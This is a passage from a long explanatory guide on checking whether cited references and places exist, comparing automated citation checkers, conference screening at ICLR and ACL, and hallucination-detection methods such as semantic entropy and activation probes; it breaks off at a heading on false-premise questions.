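How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let p be your estimate, before searching, of the chance that something exists, and let d be the chance that your search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the chance that it exists becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a source exists, and let d be the chance that your search would find it if it does. For a recent article in a major journal, d might be 95%, and a failed search lowers the chance that the article exists to about 5%. For a letter in an archive that has put few of its records online, d might be only 30%, and a failed search still leaves a 41% chance that the letter exists. These values of d are guesses, but even a rough guess can stop you from reading too much into a failed search.

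Several failed searches are weak evidence that a reference or place is invented if they all use the same data. Two indexes that get their records from the same publishers tend to miss the same papers. A journal's contents list is a better second check because it doesn't depend on an index having included the article. Likewise, for a place on a campus, the university's map is more useful than another search of travel websites.

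You can justifiably say that something "does not exist" if a complete list that should include it leaves it out, and you have ruled out a different spelling, date or location. For a journal article, this means it isn't in the stated issue, its title doesn't appear anywhere else in any language it might be in, and it isn't in the author's full publication list. For a lake on a campus, its absence from a detailed, current official map covering every campus would normally be enough. A statement from the supposed author or the university that it doesn't exist is even stronger evidence.

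In other cases, it is better to write "not found" than "fake", and to record where and when you looked. The next person can then see what remains to be checked from a note such as "No article with this title in the journal's 2022 contents list or in two indexes".

How much evidence you need also depends on what you plan to do with the result. If you are deciding whether to cite a paper, "not found" is enough reason to leave it out. An editor who suspects an author of citing an invented paper needs stronger evidence, and should ask the author for a copy before making an accusation.

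## Checking many references with software

Looking up one reference by hand can take several minutes, which is manageable for an essay but not for a conference. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. If each listed 40 references, there would be about 780,000 to check. Several research groups have therefore built tools that look up references in bulk.

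Most of these tools follow a similar sequence. They extract the reference list, split each entry into fields such as title and authors, query bibliographic databases and compare the fields with the results. They then search the web for anything the databases didn't return, use a language model to judge doubtful cases and pass flagged references to a person. A mistake at any step can make a real reference look invented or let an invented one through.

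### From a PDF to a flag

The easiest input is BibTeX, a plain-text format that labels each field. A PDF is harder, because a reference may run over two columns or two pages and software can misread letters. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, a tool that has a language model compare the extracted text with an image of the entry. A parser with fixed rules extracted the authors' names correctly in 85.6% of entries, and the language model's rereading raised that to 98.2%. Even so, CiteTracer wrongly classed 69 of 1,015 correct references as hallucinated when it worked from PDFs, about twice the rate from BibTeX (34 of 1,023).

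Software can also make mistakes when it splits an entry into fields. If it drops "et al." from a shortened author list, the reference seems to leave out most of its authors. The detector on AtomGPT, a website of AI tools for scientists, uses a small language model to split entries. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same reference can produce different fields on different runs, and occasionally a different verdict.

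The next step is to query databases. AtomGPT's detector searches only Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers. If the index lacks a paper, or the service is too busy to respond, the reference scores zero, just as an invented one might. CiteTracer queries eight sources. CiteAnchor (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026, *CITEANCHOR*) chooses its sources according to whether the entry looks like a paper, a book or a web page.

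Extra searches can lead software to flag more correct references if it treats each failed search as a warning. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested reference checkers on 2,526 BibTeX entries, some real and some false. When they let Claude Sonnet 4.6 run up to five lookups per entry, it caught more false references but also flagged 43% of the correct ones, about 3.4 times its rate without lookups. The model tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found nothing. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging an entry only if every source lacks it or a record contradicts it.

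Saved results cause the opposite problem. The tool CiteAudit (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stores verified references and accepts a new one immediately if its text is similar enough to a stored one. This saves searches, but a false reference that differs from a real one by a single title word might get through.

Comparing fields requires some tolerance, because correct references vary. Authors shorten journal names, use initials and cite a preprint whose year differs from that of the published version. With too little tolerance, software flags "Kate" where the database has "Katherine". With too much, it passes a near copy. AtomGPT's detector gives the title, authors and journal a similarity score from 0 to 100 each, then combines them:

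S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The detector marks a reference "verified" at 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. If it can't extract the authors or the journal, it uses the title's score in their place. One invented reference in its test had exactly the title of a real paper, an author score of 33.3 and no readable journal. The detector marked it "verified" with a score of 83.3, made up of 60 for the title, 8.3 for the authors and 15 for the journal.

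The title carries more weight than the authors, which Neralla and colleagues acknowledge is the wrong way round. Across 100 invented references, the average title score was 62 and the average author score was 8, so the author names revealed the fakes far more often. The year isn't scored, so a reference that dated Cheng and colleagues' 2023 benchmark to 2021 would lose no points.

A web search can find reports, blog posts and workshop papers that the databases lack, but it can also find copies of an invented reference. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, a reference to a nonexistent survey about deploying language models had the preprint number of an unrelated paper. CiteAudit accepted the reference and cited a web page that reproduced its title and authors. CiteAnchor rejected it because the number belonged to a different paper and no bibliographic record had the title.

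The way software presents the remaining cases to a language model greatly affects the results. CiteTracer uses one of three sets of instructions for each case, depending on whether the reference looks valid, uncertain or hallucinated. Li and colleagues measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of a tool's flags that are right with the share of cases it catches, and is low if either is low. When they replaced the three sets with one general set, F1 for the uncertain class fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100. CiteAnchor's F1 for false references fell from 84.1 to 64.3 when its model had to reach a single overall verdict from the same records.

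Models that judge from memory alone do badly on recent papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the correct references in Kim and colleagues' main set, which were nearly all from 2021 to 2023. For correct references from 2024 and 2025, it wrongly flagged 76%. Changing the wording of the instructions could shift a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Telling a chatbot to search isn't a dependable fix, because the chatbots Shi and colleagues tested didn't reliably do so.

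Finally, a person checks the flagged entry by hand. This goes faster if the software shows which field failed and which records it compared, because the person can start with the contradiction instead of repeating the whole search.

### How four tools performed

Precision is the share of flagged references that are false, and recall is the share of false references that the tool flags. The table gives both for the four tools. A reference counts as flagged if the tool labels it "hallucinated" or "fake".

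| Tool | Output | Test data | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Entries it can neither confirm nor rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | One of 12 codes, grouped as real, potential or hallucinated | 2,450 references made for the test, in BibTeX | 97.1 | 99.8 | Potential, for a person to check |
| CiteTracer | As above | 957 false references from rejected papers | Not measurable | 97.1 | Potential (28 of the 957) |
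| CiteAudit | Real or fake | 3,356 references from real papers, 467 of them false | 74.9 | 95.1 | Fake |
| CiteAnchor | Real or fake, with a corrected source where it finds one | The same 3,356 | 87.5 | 80.9 | Still real or fake, but it can decline to name a source |
| AtomGPT's detector | Verified, partial or likely hallucinated, with scores | 100 false references from published papers | Not measurable | 94, or 66 without "partial" | Partial or likely hallucinated, depending on the score |

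Two of the tests contained only false references, so they don't measure how often a tool wrongly flags correct ones. A program that flagged every reference would have scored 100% on both, as Neralla and colleagues point out about their own test.

Only CiteAudit and CiteAnchor have precision and recall figures that can be compared on references from real papers. CiteAudit wrongly flagged 149 correct references, compared with 54 for CiteAnchor, but it missed only 23 false ones, compared with 89. An editor with little time for checking would prefer CiteAnchor, while someone checking the references in a drug safety review might accept CiteAudit's extra false alarms to miss fewer false references.

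The scores also depend on the language model inside the tool. CiteAudit's published figures come from runs with Gemini 3 Flash. When Tong and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.6 Luna, recall fell to 77.3%, and with a small open model it fell to 47.5%. They were testing a competing tool and kept instructions that its developers had used with Gemini, so some of the drop may come from instructions that suited the other models less well. A buyer should still ask which model produced an advertised score.

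The recall measured on real cases is probably too high in two of the tests, because their false references were mostly found with software and any that the software missed were left out. AtomGPT's 100 came from a scan by GPTZero, a company that sells a reference checker, and 807 of CiteTracer's 957 came from ICLR, which also used software to find them.

Artificial test references are also a problem because they are usually tidier than those in real papers. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in CiteAudit's artificial set, but 1,379 of the 2,889 from real papers. Shi and colleagues argue that the artificial set is realistic because GPTZero's checker caught about 72% of the false references in both sets. That comparison leaves out correct references, of which the checker wrongly flagged 17% in the artificial set and 47% in the real one. CiteTracer's 97.1% precision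 was measured on artificial data, so it may be lower on ordinary bibliographies.

### Why "real or fake" is too little

CiteAudit calls a reference fake if no matching work turns up or if any important field conflicts with the record. The label therefore covers both a paper that nobody wrote and a real paper listed with the wrong authors. Tong and colleagues checked the false references in CiteAudit's real-world set by hand and kept 423 of them. For 252, they could identify the work the reference was meant to describe, and in 185 of those only the authors were wrong. A writer can correct those names in a minute, but when the cited work doesn't exist, it's also unclear where the claim it supports came from.

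A tool that can only label references real or fake also can't report "not found", which is the accurate result if a database is down or a report exists only on an agency's website. It has to label the reference real or fake without having confirmed either.

CiteTracer's 12 codes are more useful. Three cover correct references, including those with harmless differences such as initials. Another three cover uncertain cases: a possible variant of an author's name, a source such as a blog post that scholarly databases don't list, and a minor detail such as a volume number that no database records. The remaining six show which field is wrong, from the title to the page numbers. The label "hallucinated" is too strong for these six, because they include errors such as a wrong year, which people made long before chatbots existed.

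CiteAnchor also tries to name the intended source. It flagged and proposed a source for 65.9% of the 252 references whose intended work could be identified, and 95.2% of its proposals were right. For 92.4% of the other 171 references, it correctly called the reference fake and offered no replacement, compared with 31.0% for the same model with ordinary web search. Offering no replacement matters in these cases because a wrong suggestion would swap one false reference for another.

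There is no agreed definition of which errors make a reference hallucinated. Kim and colleagues found that a different checker ranked first when they counted real works with wrong details as acceptable. Two tools can therefore report different totals for the same paper even when both search correctly.

### When most flags are false

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false flags if invented references are rare. Suppose a collection has 40,000 references, of which 200 are invented. A tool that catches 95% of the invented ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 190 invented references and 796 real ones.

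| | Invented | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 796 | 986 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 39,004 | 39,014 |
| Total | 200 | 39,800 | 40,000 |

The precision is 190/986, or about 19%, so roughly four flags in five are false. There are so many more real references than invented ones that the 2% of real references flagged by mistake outnumber the 95% of invented ones flagged correctly.

The same effect would lower the published precision figures. About 14% of the references in the real-world test of CiteAudit and CiteAnchor were false, compared with 0.5% in this example. If both tools kept their measured error rates on the 40,000 references, CiteAnchor's precision would fall from 87.5% to about 18%, and CiteAudit's from 74.9% to about 8%. Kim and colleagues got a similar result when 2% of references were false. Among the checkers they hadn't helped design, Gemini 2.5 Pro without lookups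 had the highest precision, about 16%, and it caught fewer than half of the false references.

A tool with 19% precision can still save a great deal of work. If a person needs five minutes per reference, checking the 986 flagged references takes about 82 hours, while checking all 40,000 would take more than 3,300. About one in 3,900 of the unflagged references is invented, a much lower rate than before screening. However, a flag alone doesn't justify rejecting a paper.

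A second check can remove many of the false flags. Suppose another tool with the same error rates rechecks only the 986 flagged references. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first tool's, it keeps about 180 of the true flags and 16 of the false ones. Precision rises to about 92%, and the person's work falls to around 16 hours. Missed inventions increase from 10 to about 20, because the second tool clears some references that the first correctly flagged.

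In practice, the two tools will often make the same mistakes, because databases tend to miss the same works. If the second tool repeats half of the first tool's false alarms, 398 remain and precision is only about 31%. As with checks by hand, the second tool should use a different kind of evidence, such as a journal's contents list.

Kim and colleagues tested a two-stage design. A program with fixed rules, bibtex-updater, settles the clear cases, and a language model with lookups examines only those the program leaves uncertain. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the second stage, the design caught 99.0% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the correct ones. The researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper bound. At 3.7%, the design would still wrongly flag nearly 1,500 of the 40,000 references.

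The software costs little. Tong and colleagues estimate that CiteAnchor's model calls and paid searches cost about $12 for 3,356 references. Russinovich and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom References* that one scan of a whole conference cost about four cents per paper. They released the checker, RefChecker, as open-source software. The main expense is people's time, which depends largely on the number of false flags.

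### Screening at ICLR and NeurIPS

For 2026, ICLR had people check the references its software flagged before imposing any penalty. Its retrospective on the review process (ICLR, 2026) describes a system that extracted the references from each submission and checked them against several bibliographic databases and a web search. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of individual papers, examined the flagged references first. The program chairs, who run the selection, then checked every flagged reference. At least three people looked at each flagged paper.

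If the chairs confirmed that a reference was invented, they rejected the paper without further review, a step known as desk rejection. Authors could appeal if they thought the flag was wrong. In a policy published during the review period, ICLR (2025) had announced a similar safeguard for software that detects AI-written text. The conference would act on a detector's result only after a chair had checked the paper.

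ICLR acknowledges that its reference checker had a "significant false positive rate" but gives no figure. Its one example is a paper with a non-English title that the authors had translated into English. The retrospective also omits how many appeals there were and how many decisions the chairs reversed, so outsiders can't work out how often the human checks failed. The design was still sound, because a person can easily recognise a translated title.

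Much less is certain about NeurIPS 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. Tong and colleagues write that it ran an automated reference check and passed the flags to human reviewers, but their source is a Reddit thread, which is weak evidence and doesn't establish who made the final decision, how authors could respond or how many flags were wrong. The conference's 2026 reviewing guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track do make authors responsible for everything in a paper, including text an AI tool helped to write, and require them to verify their citations.

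The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) also checked the final versions of papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. In its statement on desk rejections, ACL says that reviewers had earlier identified many nonexistent references, and that the final check still found them in more than 100 accepted papers. Checking at that stage means fewer papers to screen, but an author could lose an accepted paper because of a mistaken flag.

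### Figures from companies that sell checkers

Some of the best-known numbers come from GPTZero staff, and the company has a commercial interest in them. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports 100 invented references in accepted papers. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, reports more than 50 in papers under review. According to Neralla and colleagues, a member of GPTZero's team verified each of the 100 by hand. Manual verification removes false flags but can't add invented references the software missed, so the total is more likely to be too low than too high. The total also doesn't show how many correct references the staff had to discard.

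Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions. ICLR's retrospective doesn't name the system it used, so it's unclear whether its remark about false positives refers to GPTZero's product.

Outside researchers have reported much worse results. GPTZero's checker flagged 47% of the correct references in CiteAudit's real-world set, with a precision of 19.9%, and Li and colleagues measured false alarms on 37% of the correct references in their PDFs. Both groups wrote their own tests and were promoting their own tools, so they aren't neutral either. A conference choosing a checker would learn more by running each candidate on a few hundred references from its own past papers and checking every flag by hand.

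## Detecting invention from the model's own behaviour

Few databases list things like a letter in an archive or a pond on a campus, so searching them is little help. Other methods look for signs of invention in the model itself. Many compare several answers to the same question, on the theory that a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned but gives a different answer each time if it is making one up. Others use the probabilities the model gave to the words in a single answer, or the internal values it computed while writing. None of these methods tests whether the named thing exists, so they can suggest which names to check but can't confirm that a name is real.

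### Asking the same question several times

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tried this on references. They asked six models of the time, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2, for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for the exact words found nothing. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and each expert's judgements matched the Bing results on at least 99. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, the lowest rate of the six.

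The researchers then asked each model direct and indirect questions about the titles it had generated. The direct question was whether the paper exists. They asked it in three wordings, took ten answers to each, and recorded the share that contained "yes". The indirect question was who wrote the paper. They asked it three times in separate sessions, had the same model estimate how far the author lists overlapped, and averaged the estimates. The idea came from police work, where detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions.

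Suppose the student planning the birdwatching trip opens ten new conversations and asks in each who wrote the 2025 paper on herons in Shanghai's parks. The answers are Chen and Wang (twice), Chen and Liu, Chen and Wu, Wang and Xu, Liu and Zhang, Zhang and Ma, Zhou and Ma, Li and Zhao, and Sun and Gao. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and each pair can share up to two names, so the maximum is 90 shared names. These answers have 12: six from Chen, who is in four answers, three from Wang, who is in three, and one each from Liu, Zhang and Ma. The overlap is 12/90, or about 13%. Ten answers about *Silent Spring* would almost certainly all name Rachel Carson, an overlap of 100%. The low overlap is a good reason to doubt the heron paper. Some of that 13% may be chance, because these surnames are common, so full names would make a better test.

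With GPT-4, the indirect question had an AUROC of 0.878 and the plainest direct question 0.887, where guessing would give 0.5. The indirect question did better than the direct ones with ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and averaging both kinds worked best. Neither kind was much use with the smallest Llama 2 model.

Those models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but their mistakes are still instructive. A model may produce a real paper's title without being able to recall who wrote it, which makes the paper look invented. In all three sessions, GPT-4 also attributed an invented book, *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Similarly, a model asked ten times what surrounds Yanqi Lake at Fudan might describe the real Yanqi Lake, in Huairou, every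 time.

A simpler approach is to repeat the original request and keep only the references that appear more than once. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a database record, compared with 28.6% of those it gave once. The match rate also rose with agreement between models, from 16.5% for titles that only one model gave to 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more. It's better to compare models from different companies, because GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, both from OpenAI, gave many of the same titles.

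A reference that appears only once isn't necessarily entirely invented. Most of the references that Naser classed as hallucinated closely resembled a real paper, and only 6% had no detectable resemblance to any indexed work. Keeping only the repeated references probably also favours famous papers, since all the models tended to cite highly cited work.

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference. The invented references listed fewer authors, and 5% of them included "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones. The classifier's AUROC averaged 0.834 on models left out of its training, but was only 0.672 on Kimi K2.5. A low score could help decide which references to check first, but is too weak to use for anything else.

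SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, extends repeated questioning to whole passages. The software generates several more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the first one. It can compare them in five ways, one of which is to ask a language model. It needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with closed commercial models.

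### Semantic entropy

Author lists are fairly easy to compare. Full sentences are harder, because "It's Yanqi Lake" and "The lake is called Yanqi Lake" differ in wording but not in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true as well. A language model, or a smaller program trained for the purpose, makes that judgement. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

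H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_M ln p_M)

Here M is the number of groups and each p is the share of the answers in one group. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers to a question about the name of Fudan's lake. Four are Yanqi Lake, three are that Fudan has no lake, two are Ri Hu and one is Yan Lake. Then

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides by that maximum to put the score between 0 and 1, which makes the score here 0.56. The score applies to the question as a whole, so the two correct mentions of Ri Hu get the same 0.56 as the invented names.

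Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that treated every wording as a different answer. The models were small and medium-sized and dated from 2023. Grouping answers by meaning can also produce errors, as in one example where it separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and so flagged a correct answer.

Long answers need an extra step, because a new version of a biography may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes another method that samples 25 new answers to the original prompt and sorts them by whether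 they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

The main drawback is the computation needed to generate so many answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes using Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by predicting the entropy from the model's internal activity, with some loss of accuracy.

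### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Survey of Hallucination Detection Methods for Large Language Models*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, reviews discouraging evidence about this method. Ren and colleagues found that models overestimated their ability before answering and tended to judge their answers correct afterwards. Wen and colleagues found that larger models, such as Llama 3 70B, were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. Naming an obscure lake is a hard task, so a model is likely to be overconfident when a reader most needs a warning.

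A developer can instead ask the model whether its answer is true and look up the probability it gives to the word "True". This method had an AUROC of 0.698 in tests by Farquhar and colleagues. It seemed to improve with model size, so it may do better with current models.

Some companies' APIs, the interfaces through which developers' software uses a model, also return the probability of each token in the answer. These probabilities are hard to combine into one useful score. Suppose "Yanqi" had a probability of 5% and each of the next nine tokens had 95%. The geometric mean, a common way of adjusting for length, is 71%, which hides the one doubtful word. Varshney and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, therefore use the lowest probability among the important words. But a low probability may reflect only a choice of wording. If a model is equally likely to write "Ri Hu" and "Sun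 Lake", neither can have a probability above 50%, though both are right.

Post-training can also make a model's probabilities less reliable, as OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 showed. Those charts don't show how well newer chatbots are calibrated on names, but names given a 90% probability may not be right 90% of the time. The probabilities may still help rank names by how likely they are to be right, and a developer can test a few hundred names with known answers to see how often names in each probability range are right.

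*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) calibrates its scores in a related way. It measures how uncertain the model was at each token, combines the average with the highest value, and compares both with a reference distribution. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this was about as accurate as methods that sample several answers, though it needs only one. It is the most promising of the methods here that need little computation, but the benchmarks did not include long reports full of names.

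If an API doesn't return probabilities, a developer can run the answer through a separate open model and use that model's probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty, not the first's. A real but obscure name may look doubtful only because it was missing from the second model's training data.

### Probes on internal activity

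An organisation that runs its own model can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers in the model's residual stream. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. This differs from looking for ready-made features for known and unknown names.

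To train a probe, the researchers needed long answers with a label on every name. They prompted models about general topics, famous people, court cases and published research, and asked for as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates and citations and searched the web for evidence of each. The researchers counted an item as invented if Claude found it unsupported or couldn't find enough information. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in passages, the procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Because so many labels are wrong, a probe's score partly measures how well it reproduces Claude's mistakes.

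For each token, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the residual stream near the end of the model, w and b are numbers learned from the labels, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. A name's score is that of its highest-scoring token, because often only part of a name or date is wrong. A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model that training adjusts together with the probe. These can change the model's answers, so the researchers also trained it to stay close to its original behaviour.

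They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and got similar results on long answers from Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B. The table gives AUROCs for the 70B model.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
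| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes' lead is largest on long answers, for which the researchers had to adapt semantic entropy. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the real items in long factual answers, the better probe caught only 72% of the invented ones. At those rates, in a report with 100 names, ten of them invented, it would catch about seven of the invented names and wrongly flag nine real ones.

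Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use. They also had the software stop mid-answer and abstain whenever a token's score was too high. On SimpleQA, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

Like the features for known and unknown names, the probes may miss a false pairing of two real things, such as Yanqi Lake and Fudan University, because they detect items that are false in themselves. The labels sometimes covered longer phrases, such as a false statement of where something happened, so a probe might still catch "on the Fudan campus", but nobody tested such cases separately.

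The probes transferred fairly well to new subjects. Their training data included no prompts from the medical test, yet their AUROC on it was as high as on the general factual questions. Answer length mattered more. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

A probe built for one model can also check text from another, if the first model reads that text. AUROCs were then typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, so a company could use an open model to screen answers from a closed chatbot. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model can't recall some of the facts that a large one gets right. The largest model in the test had 70 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the leading commercial chatbots of 2026.

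### Names that a model invents every time

Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT both depend entirely on how a model spreads its probability over possible answers. If it gives nearly all of that probability to one false name, its answers agree and the name looks reliable. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy is for wrong answers that vary at random, which they call confabulations, not for errors a model makes consistently.

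In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores were almost inevitable, because they had selected errors on which all the answers agreed. A score below 0.5 means the method rated these errors as safer than correct answers, some of which vary.

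Other methods also got worse, which is more informative. Scores for probes trained and tested on the same set of questions fell from between 0.86 and 0.96 to between 0.75 and 0.86. Probes trained on one set and tested on the other usually did worse still. For Mistral 12B on self-consistent trivia errors, the AUROC dropped from 0.82 to 0.69. The good transfer that Obeso and colleagues found may therefore not extend to errors a model repeats.

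Self-consistent errors also make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion weights. Errors that varied became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that trend continues, a method that relies on disagreement will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

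There is less evidence about invented names. In Naser's audit, 11.1% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs had no database match, though some of these were garbled versions of real papers. Agrawal and colleagues examined 30 invented titles each from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and one title in each set had the highest possible overlap score. Models also repeat some invented software packages from run to run, which attackers can exploit. None of these studies covered places.

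A model that consistently gives a wrong answer has not always learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when other tests show that they have the right one. *HACK* (2025) therefore sorts hallucinations by both certainty and knowledge. Sampling the same prompt more times won't reveal this kind of error, but rewording the prompt might produce the right answer.

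Using a second model is more promising. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues used this difference by having a second model read the first one's answer, then combining probes on both models. For self-consistent science errors by Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.88 with Llama 3.1 70B as the second model, but only to 0.84 with a smaller Qwen. This fits Naser's finding that agreement between models is a good sign. A second model wouldn't help if both had learned from the same false page.

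### Which method to use

For a chatbot user, looking the name up is usually quicker and more reliable than these methods. Agrawal and colleagues concede that consulting an index would be more accurate. Repeated questioning is worth trying when there is nothing convenient to search. The user should start a new conversation each time, switch off any memory of earlier chats, and ask for a detail, such as which building is nearest to the lake, not whether the lake exists. Different answers are a good reason not to rely on the name. If all the answers agree, the next step is to try another company's model, but anything that matters still needs to be checked against an outside source.

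A developer using an API should look up every reference in a database and use semantic entropy only for claims that no database covers. The version of semantic entropy that counts answers needs no token probabilities, but generating ten answers costs roughly ten times as much as generating one. If the API returns probabilities, a score based on a single answer is a cheaper first screen, provided the developer sets its threshold on examples from the same subject. For the most important answers, some of the money would be better spent on a second company's model than on more samples from the first.

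An organisation that runs its own model can add a probe, which needs labelled answers for training but takes almost no compute to run. Obeso and colleagues have released their labels, so a team can start with those and add a few hundred long answers on its own subject to test the result. The simple probe is the safer one to try first because it leaves the model's answers unchanged. With error rates this high, the team should look up flagged names rather than delete them. It should also look up a random sample of the names that the probe didn't flag, since any errors the model makes consistently are likely to be among them.

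## Testing models on things that do not exist, and making them invent less

A developer can test how readily a model invents names by asking it about many things that don't exist. Any description the model gives must be an invention, so nobody has to look up a right answer. The hard parts are finding names that sound real but don't refer to anything, and making sure the test doesn't reward a model simply for refusing to answer.

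### Making up names and checking them

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, invented names in two ways. The first was to swap words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, which produced species such as "Penapis lusitanica". The real species names came from ITIS, a database with more than 145,000 records, and the real medicine names came from a list of about 250,000 drugs. They checked that each mixed name did not appear in its source, and made 2,000 names for each of the four groups.

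The second set has 1,950 names of businesses, events and products that language models made up, such as Storyhouse, a supposed bookstore in Hong Kong. Models often identify their own inventions as false, so the researchers rotated roles among three models, with two proposing names and the third combining the proposals. They then searched the web to check that nothing already had the name.

The researchers asked 13 models from 2024 about these names, using ten wordings such as "Can you describe…?". Llama 3.1 70B judged whether each answer treated the thing as real, and its judgments matched people's about 95% of the time. The score is the false acceptance rate, the share of invented things that a model treats as real.

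All 13 models accepted mixed names more often than generated ones. One passage in the paper states the reverse, but its table is clear. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the mixed names and 18.7% of the generated ones. Mixed names may be more convincing because their parts are real, which would also make "Yanqi Lake at Fudan" a hard case. But the two sets cover different subjects, so the models may find obscure species harder than shops.

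Bang and colleagues also compared invented businesses and events in places that books mention often, sometimes and rarely. This comparison could have shown whether a famous location makes invention more likely, but their account is contradictory. They report the lowest acceptance rate for the middle group, then explain why models invent most there.

The same method would work for campus lakes. A tester could choose universities whose official maps show every lake and pond, then pair them with invented names, blends of real names, and names of real lakes elsewhere, such as Yanqi Lake at Fudan. HalluLens has no items of the last kind. The tester would need to check each name against the map, search for it in the local script, and drop any that remain doubtful.

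A test item can easily be wrong. A tester who assumed that Fudan University had no lake, for example, would mark "Ri Hu" as an invention, but it is the name of the lake on the Jiangwan campus. "What is the lake at Fudan called?" therefore belongs with the questions about real things. "Tell me about Yanqi Lake at Fudan" can go with the questions about invented things once somebody has checked the maps of all four campuses. A few such mistakes hardly matter among 8,000 names, but five in a set of 100 could shift a score by five points.

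The tester also has to decide in advance how to mark hedged answers. Asked about the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei", a Claude model described it as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently provide. Bang and colleagues expect a model to give no information about something that doesn't exist, so this answer fails by their standard. A separate label for hedged answers would be more informative, since a reader who sees the hedge is more likely to check the answer.

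### Questions built on false facts

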